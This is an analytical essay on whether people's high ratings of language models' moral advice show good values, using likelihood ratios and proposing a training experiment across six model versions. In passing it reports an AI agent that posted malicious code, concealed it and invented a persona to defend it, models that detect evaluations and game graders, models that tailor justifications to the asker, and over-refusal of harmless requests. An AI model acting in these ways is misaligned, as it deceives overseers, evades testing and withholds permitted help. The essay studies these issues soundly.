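If preference training causes the high ratings, models without good values would often get them too, so a high rating is weaker evidence of good values. How much weaker depends on a few probabilities that nobody has measured, but we can use invented numbers to show how they matter. The training explanation has a very different effect on our beliefs about a model's values than on our beliefs about its advice.

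### Likelihood ratios

Suppose raters judge moral advice from 200 models, half of which have good values. They give high ratings to 95 of the models with good values and 30 of the others. If we pick one of these 125 highly rated models at random, the chance that it has good values is 95 in 125, or 76%, compared with 50% for a model picked at random from all 200.

Now suppose that approval training has taught most models to write advice people like, so that 85 of the 100 models without good values also get high ratings. The highly rated group grows to 180, of which 95 have good values. A high rating then raises the chance that a model has good values only from 50% to 53%.

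The general rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the rating = odds before × P(high rating if values are good) / P(high rating if they aren't)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is about 3.2 in the first case (0.95 / 0.30) and 1.1 in the second (0.95 / 0.85). A ratio of 1 would mean the rating is no evidence either way.

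### Which assumptions matter

| Belief in good values before | High rating if values are good | High rating if they aren't | Belief after a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 48% |
| 20% | 95% | 30% | 44% |
| 20% | 95% | 85% | 22% |

Most of the drop from 76% to 53% comes from the 30% figure, which assumes that without approval training, most models with poor values would write unpopular advice. This assumption seems doubtful for a capable model that has learned from thousands of advice columns. If 75% of such models would get high ratings anyway, a high rating raises belief only to 56%, and the training explanation then lowers it by just three points, to 53%. Anyone who thinks a language model can easily write likeable moral prose should have considered the ratings weak evidence of its values from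 the start.

The 95% figure assumes that good values rarely prevent a model from getting a high rating. But a model with good values might tell people things they don't want to hear, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave such replies lower ratings. If honesty reduced the figure to 80%, a high rating would be slight evidence against good values.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a model with good values is to give highly rated moral advice than a model without them. Training weakens the evidence when it raises that chance proportionally more for models without good values. If training tripled both chances, from 30% and 10% to 90% and 30%, the ratio would still be 3, so the fact that training caused the high ratings doesn't by itself weaken the evidence.

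Someone unsure about the training explanation can average the two cases. If the 30% and 85% figures are equally likely to be right, a model without good values has a 57.5% chance of a high rating, and a high rating raises belief that the model has good values to 62%.

Additional studies add less evidence than they seem to. Ten independent high ratings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise belief from 50% to about 72%. But the published ratings of GPT-4 aren't independent. If training taught the model to please readers, it would probably please them in every study, whatever its values.

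### Belief that the advice is good

The belief that the advice is good can keep much more of its support. In the earlier example, the developer chose the highest-rated of 16 answers, and quality and appeal varied equally. The chosen answer scored 2.5 points above average, and half of that gain was quality. An answer with that score has about a 96% chance of being better than the model's average answer. The chance is the same for a single answer that happened to score 2.5 points above average, because the developer chose by rating alone.

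One model wrote all 16 answers, and picking the best one didn't change the model, so its ratings rose by 2.5 points without any improvement in its values. Real preference training does change the model, but it rewards the text, and a model can write better text without caring more about anyone.

How strongly a high rating supports an answer's quality depends on how much appeal varies and whether it conflicts with quality. If the variance of appeal is four times that of quality, the chosen answer's chance of being better than average falls to about 81%. If appeal also conflicts strongly with quality (a correlation of −0.6), the chance is only 41%, so a high rating is evidence against quality.

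The ratings are weaker evidence for comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Preference training may have made everything GPT-4 writes somewhat more appealing, and even a small effect could explain why people chose its advice over Appiah's 54% to 60% of the time. So the ratings can still support the belief that GPT-4 gives decent advice, but they are poor evidence that its advice is better than Appiah's.

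### Performance, competence and character

Several philosophers have reached a similar view without using probabilities. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and others, including Joshua May, describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the *Nature* paper's distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it. We often explain people's good performance by their competence, but the facsimile problem means we can't do the same for models, because imitation could explain their performance equally well.

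May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. He and his co-authors want tests that change one detail of a case at a time. For example, a lie to a spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but telling it on a Monday makes no difference. A competent model's judgment should reflect this. A model that only imitates moral advice is less likely to pass such a test than to get a high rating, so a pass would be stronger evidence of competence.

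In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons. He says someone can be excellent at recognizing and understanding reasons but disinclined to act on them. Advice shows at most recognition and understanding. In a paper Lazar co-wrote, Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but their experiments tested written analysis, so the same limit applies.

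Lazar's group has also found failures in what models do. The group asked models to help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules in cases where helping would harm no one. OpenAI's models refused almost as often as they did in control cases where refusal was right. xAI's Grok helped almost indiscriminately, while Claude and Gemini told the cases apart better. Lazar attributes the failures to later training rather than a lack of ability. If that is correct, training can make a model worse at acting on reasons it can understand.

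*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Ratings can do little to change the mind of someone who takes the same view of good values. If they start out thinking there is a 1% chance that a model has good values, even the stronger likelihood ratio of 3.2 raises it only to about 3%.

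Even real competence "does not guarantee one's character", as Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu write in *Crocodile Tears*. In April 2025 they tested four models on choices between values. In one case, the head of a company can afford to improve either worker safety or environmental protection, but not both. The models called such choices difficult but made them with more certainty than people had shown in earlier research.

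People in that research also found conflicts between two sacred values harder than routine choices. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings followed that pattern in 13 of 15 trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in only one. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had the better character, since a model can imitate reports of difficulty as easily as advice.

### Words without the music

Aharoni and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 had moral intelligence, even though raters in their study preferred its moral explanations. One possibility they raise is that models produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk meant to persuade without regard for whether it is true. Their reasons are that the models appear to understand without having experience and are directed to answer every prompt. Their argument does not involve preference training.

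Training could, however, explain how advice gets high ratings without being right. Moral advice is usually hard to check, and when raters can't tell whether advice is right, they reward persuasive advice equally whether it is right or wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* makes a related complaint about newer models, which on writing and conceptual tasks that are very hard to check "often feel like they're just bullshitting". The post attributes misaligned behaviour mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

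Aharoni and colleagues also compare GPT-4 to criminal psychopaths, who can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention but are said to "know the words but not the music". They think the comparison fits their ratings, which were high for intelligence and rationality but not for compassion. It fits only loosely, because raters found GPT-4 about as compassionate as the students, and we might expect a psychopath to seem less so.

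If people who lack moral concern can pass a test of moral judgment, passing it is weak evidence of concern. A pass by GPT-4 would therefore be weak evidence even if OpenAI had never trained it on human preferences.

### Approval as evidence of quality

Approval is still evidence about the advice even if training explains it, because most adults know a good deal about right and wrong. When they prefer a reply that mentions the spouse's long hours, they are probably responding to something that matters. Training on their approval should therefore pass some of their moral knowledge to the model.

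The strength of this evidence depends on the raters. Gary Marcus, who objected to favoring crowd workers' quick judgments over Appiah's, also told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right or wrong answers. The two points are in some tension, since Appiah's judgment can be more reliable only if some answers are better than others. Marcus's skepticism doesn't depend on how developers train models. Hasty raters would judge a columnist's advice poorly too, and training a model to please them would add a second problem.

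Christian Terwiesch, who ran the comparison with Appiah, raised a different worry in the same article, that a persuasive adviser can convince people its advice is good. Their approval would then come partly from the adviser's persuasiveness, which they should discount.

Other evidence of quality doesn't depend on approval. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that models' moral reasoning is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He argued that a person can learn from only so many books and experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet". That argument would apply equally to a base model, which has had no preference training.

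But Hagendorff's claim is about reasoning, and the same knowledge can be used for bad ends. He has also studied deception in language models. Given a story in which they had to protect a home's valuables from a burglar, models described sending the burglar to the wrong room, and adjusted the plan when told the burglar expected a lie.

Lazar similarly thinks models probably reason better about morality than the median person, but he doesn't base this on ratings. He doubts raters' preferences because irrelevant features such as length and style often influence them. After the study with Kilov, his group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, first without distractions and then with some added, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat transcript, and the lists largely matched.

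This suggests that the weakness Kilov and colleagues found in cases with irrelevant details may not be typical of current models. However, matching lists show only that the distractions didn't change a model's answer, and a model could overlook the same fact both times. Lazar also acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones, though a very small model did poorly on it.

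### The origin of a skill

Someone could reply that explaining where a skill came from doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A pupil who learned arithmetic to win a teacher's praise can still add correctly. It would be a mistake to reject moral advice because of how a model learned to give it.

That is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the advice is bad or the values are false. The more modest evidence claim is that the training explanation weakens support for a belief without supporting the opposite one. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees removes a reason to think the room is at 20, but gives no reason to think it is at another temperature. In the worked example, belief in good values falls to 53%, which is still above 50%.

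The pupil's case also differs from moral advice because the teacher can check the sums, so the pupil earns praise by getting them right. A rater can check whether a reply to the trust-fund letter fits the facts in it, but not whether the model would be honest in the husband's place.

### People learn from approval too

Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for lying, and an advice columnist may lose the column if readers dislike the advice. If learning from approval undermines the evidence for a model, it seems to undermine the evidence for people too.

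The rating studies make this objection harder to dismiss, because their human texts had also been screened for approval. Aharoni and colleagues chose the student explanations partly by how much their own raters agreed with them. They saw no need to select among GPT-4's answers, because they considered its training on a vast body of human text to be an extensive selection process already.

The objection is right that a well-liked column is weak evidence of the columnist's character, for the same reason that well-liked advice is weak evidence of a model's values. But we rarely judge people by their writing alone. We can see whether a columnist keeps promises when doing so is against their interests, and we know from long experience how people's words tend to relate to their conduct. We have much less of that experience with models, and it quickly becomes outdated when developers change how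 they train them.

So treating people and models alike doesn't restore the evidence from ratings. It means we should conclude less from the column, and any difference in what we conclude about people and models has to come from other kinds of evidence. For models, that evidence includes mismatches such as GPT-5.5 giving away a whole lottery prize when the question is asked on its own but suggesting giving away about a third of it in conversation.

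### Written principles and AI judges

The training explanation assumes that people's approval shaped the models. Newer models also learn from written principles and from other models' judgments, so the explanation may apply less to them. If a developer trained a model without lay approval, laypeople's ratings would be a more independent test of its advice, so a high rating would be better evidence that the advice is good.

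The change does less to strengthen the evidence about values. A model that ranks answers by a document describing good character will reward answers that express good character. Training on those rankings can teach a model without good values to write such answers, just as training on contractors' preferences can. A high rating therefore remains likely even without good values, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

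AI judges may also share lay people's taste. A judge trained on human preferences could reward the same tactful wording that people reward. If it does, a study of the new model's ratings would partly measure the influence of the earlier human raters.

### Values that training might instil

Perhaps a model that is rewarded for considerate answers for long enough becomes considerate. People sometimes acquire a virtue by practising it to win praise, and nothing in the mathematics of training rules this out for a model.

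The possibility that preference training gives models good values changes what we believe before we see any rating. Suppose we think this training gives 70% of models good values. If the other 30% would still get high ratings 85% of the time, a high rating raises our belief that a model has good values from 70% to 72%. Someone could reasonably end up confident in the model, but nearly all of that confidence would come from what they think training does.

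Lazar's group has some evidence that later training produces more orderly preferences. They wrote statements in seven versions, with each version giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last, and had models choose between these and other statements. A coherent model should choose the stronger versions more often. The base model GLM 4.5 scored 10% on this test, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

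Coherence seemed higher on subjects close to the models' alignment training than on other subjects. Lazar suspects that the trained character may not extend far beyond familiar subjects, but his group has yet to test this. If he is right, a model might have something like real values about honesty in marriage, where raters have judged many answers, but few settled values about less common problems. Coherent preferences can also be bad, so the test only partly supports the idea that a model has good values.

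Other findings suggest a less stable kind of learning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers detected moral concepts in models' internal activity. It also describes models whose concrete judgments didn't match their abstract principles, and models that adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model that adapts its justifications this way could earn high ratings from readers who disagree with one another.

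Training might also teach a model to work out what the grader rewards. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), this reliably scores well under almost any reward, so it may become more common as reinforcement learning continues. The paper cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader increased over a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. That run focused on capabilities, so it shows how models can respond to grading in general but not how preference training affects moral advice.

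*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned publicly in Toronto in November 2026 that RLHF gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people. Hinton added that getting a model to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

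His main example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second persona, posing as a user, to argue that the code was reasonable. If a programmer had asked Claude whether to do this, it would very probably have advised against it. The case shows that a model can give good advice and still behave very badly, but it doesn't show how often models behave this way or that preference training was the cause.

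Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano has also said models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. This is a problem for behavioural tests as well as for ratings, because a model that detects a test of its honesty may pass it for the wrong reason. Better grading would remove some bad incentives. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

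## Designing an experiment that separates the explanations

Researchers could test the training explanation by building several versions of one open model that differ only in the feedback they were trained on, and asking people to rate moral advice from each. They would have to train most of these versions themselves, because published checkpoints mix several influences.

### Six versions of one model

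Every version starts from the same base model.

| Version | Training after the base stage |
|---|---|
| Base | None, but the prompt contains a few letters with replies |
| Human SFT | Imitates answers that people wrote |
| Model SFT | Imitates answers that preference-trained models wrote to the same prompts |
| Human SFT + preference | Human SFT, then preference training on people's choices |
| Model SFT + preference | Model SFT, then the same preference training |
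| Human SFT + non-moral preference | Human SFT, then preference training on choices that involve no moral conversations |

The most informative comparison is between a model fine-tuned only on human-written responses and the same model after preference training. The first model has only learned to imitate people, so if preference training raises its ratings, the increase comes directly from training on human approval.

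Comparing model SFT with human SFT estimates how much approval reaches a model through its examples. The estimate could be too high, because the models that wrote those examples may also know more than the human writers. Adding preference training to model SFT shows whether it produces a further gain, which may depend on the examples. In Bhatia and colleagues' work, DPO strongly reinforced positions that SFT had already made common, but moved the model only partway toward positions it rarely took.

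The base version shows how highly rated a model's advice can be after pretraining alone. People should write the example replies in its prompt, since the model could otherwise copy a style that raters had already approved.

The version without moral conversations shows whether a model needs approval of its moral advice to get better ratings for it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may not. The paper describes an open Swiss model whose 8-billion-parameter version was trained on another model's ratings of helpfulness. That version's score for following the project's published charter rose by 22.5 points, although the ratings weren't about the charter. The prompts did include safety questions, so some of the training may have concerned moral matters. A clean test would replace those prompts with an equal number on other subjects.

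The set of human-written answers needn't be huge, since InstructGPT's set covered only about 13,000 prompts. But a contractor can now easily paste in a chatbot's answer, so researchers would have to supervise the writing.

### Open models that could serve

*What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 audit of pretraining disclosure, examined 41 model releases. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) classes 14 of them as open source or reproducible and the other 27 as open in their weights only. This experiment also needs the data and checkpoints from later stages. At least three recent families provide them:

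| Family | Parameters | Stages published after the base model | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | A large model's answers over a small one's, and GPT judges |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | Qwen judges |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active at a time | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Pairs of contrasting answers |

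Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) also release the training code and data mixtures with their *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. The newest model family, Olmicro, came out on 30 November 2026 with checkpoints from throughout training. However, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes only base models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.

The last column of the table shows the main reason to train new versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built many of their preference pairs by treating an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected, without anyone judging either answer. A rise in ratings between the published SFT and DPO checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence about human approval. Researchers could instead train on the human choices in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or Community Alignment.

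The published SFT checkpoints have a similar problem. OLMo 3's SFT data include many model-written answers, and its developers replaced older ones with answers from GPT-4.1. Its chat model also began SFT from a checkpoint already trained to write out its reasoning.

A model labeled "base" may already have been trained on instruction data. OLMo 3's developers added such data, along with reasoning traces, late in base training, so researchers might prefer an earlier checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint can reverse a result. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers less often after SFT than its base version did, but more than twice as often as the checkpoint immediately before SFT, which did so 24.5% of the time.

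Published checkpoints are still useful for a cheap pilot. *Coopshift* (2026) lists a base, an SFT and a later aligned checkpoint for each of seven families. It also warns that InternLM2 has two published base models, only one of which is the parent of its SFT model.

Training the new versions would be affordable. Ettinger and colleagues ran four 36-hour jobs, each on 256 processors, to find a good SFT setting for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. That comes to about $74,000 at their price of $2 per processor-hour, and training on 13,000 examples would cost far less.

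### Dilemmas, advisers and raters

The trust-fund letter is unsuitable because newer models may have been trained on it and on published discussions of it. Researchers could instead recruit several hundred people to each describe a moral problem they currently face. These askers would rate replies to their own problem, and bystanders would rate the same replies, so any difference between the two groups' ratings would come from the rater's role and not from the material. Since a base model might give harmful advice, a counsellor would have to screen the replies before anyone rated them.

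Experienced counsellors, columnists and philosophers would write the human replies, spending at least an hour on each and using no AI help. If two advisers answer each letter, researchers should pick one reply at random, because picking the better-liked one would select the human advice for approval too.

Raters would choose between two replies and also score each one, since a forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference. For a second round, one editor would rewrite every reply in the same style and to the same length without changing its reasons. Length needs particular care because preference training nearly doubled the average reply from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, from 253 to 495 tokens (words or parts of words).

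The raters should include laypeople and ethicists from at least two countries, one of which supplied few of the choices in the preference data. If a model has learned the tastes of particular raters, its gain in ratings should be smaller in that country.

Researchers can easily apply two independent standards to every version. The first is coverage, the share of the important facts that a reply uses, and the second is consistency when the asker reverses the question. A third measure, the asker's regret after three months, would take longer and would work only for askers who followed the advice.

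### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Training explanation | Good advice learned from text | Wording | Evidence against the training explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding preference training to human SFT | Ratings rise, and coverage and consistency lag behind | Ratings barely change | Ratings rise, but not for style-matched replies | Ratings don't rise |
| Base and human SFT against the preference-trained versions | Clearly lower ratings | Similar ratings, if the replies are coherent | Lower ratings until styles match | Similar ratings |
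| Model SFT against human SFT | Higher ratings for model SFT | Similar ratings if coverage is similar | Higher ratings until styles match | Similar ratings, which would count against approval passed on through examples |
| Preference training without moral conversations | A gain if the model learned general habits, little if it learned popular verdicts | Little gain | Nearly the full gain | None on its own |
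| Ethicists against laypeople | A smaller gain from preference training among ethicists | Similar ratings | A smaller gain only if ethicists care less about style | An equal gain, which would count against the gap claim |

If the AI advice was instead rated highly because the human competition was weak, every version of the model should do worse against human advisers who have had enough time, whatever its training.

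Ratings, coverage and consistency could also rise together. The causal claim would then be true, but the gap claim would lose much of its support. Researchers could then examine pairs of replies with equal coverage. If raters still favoured the preference-trained version in those pairs, something other than coverage would explain their preference.

If ratings didn't rise at all, the training explanation could still be right, because the training might have been too weak. In one test on the smaller Apertus model, Xu and colleagues found that DPO on a fixed set of answers left its score for following precise instructions at about 80%, while DPO on answers the model wrote during training raised it to 86%. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what would show that the training was strong enough. For example, they could require that, on general questions, new raters prefer the trained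 version's answers at least 60% of the time. If the model met that condition and ratings of its moral advice still didn't rise, weak training would be an unlikely explanation.

Researchers can't test the evidence claim with these six versions alone, because nobody knows what values any of them has. To test it, they could add a version trained to deceive users when deception is to its advantage, and have people rate its moral advice too. Those ratings would help estimate the chance that a model without good values gets a high rating, which was the most important invented number in the earlier probability examples.

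### How many raters

GPT-4's lead over Appiah was small, so the experiment must be able to detect differences of about five percentage points. Suppose one version wins 60% of its comparisons with the human advisers and another wins 55%. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of independent judgments needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

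The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

Several judgments from one rater are not independent, because someone who likes blunt advice will tend to choose it each time. The intraclass correlation measures how similar judgments from the same rater are. If it is 0.1 and each rater makes five judgments, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each version then needs about 2,140 judgments from about 430 raters, and all six versions together need about 2,600 raters.

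Comparing two versions directly requires far fewer judgments than comparing each with the human advisers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a version that beats the advisers 60% of the time should beat one that wins 55% in about 55% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 780 independent judgments in total, compared with 3,060 for the separate comparisons. With five judgments per rater, 220 raters would be enough.

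Ethicists are harder to recruit, and asking each one to judge more pairs helps only up to a point. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, they never provide more information than ten independent judgments. If each ethicist judged 40 pairs, about 96 ethicists could detect a 55% preference for one version over another. Showing that this preference was weaker than a 60% preference among laypeople would take about 190 ethicists.

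The number of dilemmas matters too. Suppose the true difference between two versions averages five points but varies from dilemma to dilemma with a standard deviation of ten. With 430 raters per version, power falls from 80% to the following levels:

| Dilemmas | Power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 42% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 400 | 77% |

Meincke and colleagues used twenty letters. Recruiting more raters can't fully make up for using so few.

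### Ways it could go wrong

A drop in incoherent replies could be mistaken for better moral advice. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, preference training cut the share of degenerate outputs from 10.6% to 3.3%. If such replies always lost and coherent ones won 60% of the time at both stages, this change alone would raise the win rate from 53.6% to 58.0%. That is nearly as large as the difference the experiment is meant to detect, and base models may produce even more incoherent text. Researchers should apply the same coherence filter to every version and report results with and without it. The filter must not judge quality, because removing coherent but poor advice would help the weakest versions most.

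Raters may also recognize AI text and mark it down. If preference training makes a model's style easier to recognize, comparisons with human advisers will understate the training's effect. Direct comparisons between versions of the model largely avoid this problem, since a model wrote both replies. Researchers can also ask raters to guess the source of each reply after they finish all their ratings, so that the question can't influence them.

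People should supply all the ratings and check the coverage scores. AI judges would cost less, but they may share the bias that the experiment is meant to measure. Xu and colleagues' AI judge scored answers separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the four scores were highly correlated. An honesty score from such a judge would probably rise whenever the answer became more appealing, so it couldn't serve as an independent standard.

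Finally, models of this size may not represent the strongest ones. A small model may know less about ethics, so preference training would have less knowledge to elicit, or it may write so poorly that training has more to fix. Running the experiment at two sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size, but the same training recipe may not work for both. The method that worked for the smaller Apertus model gave short, brittle replies in the larger one until its developers added another round of DPO. The companies that build the strongest models could make the same comparisons with their unreleased checkpoints.
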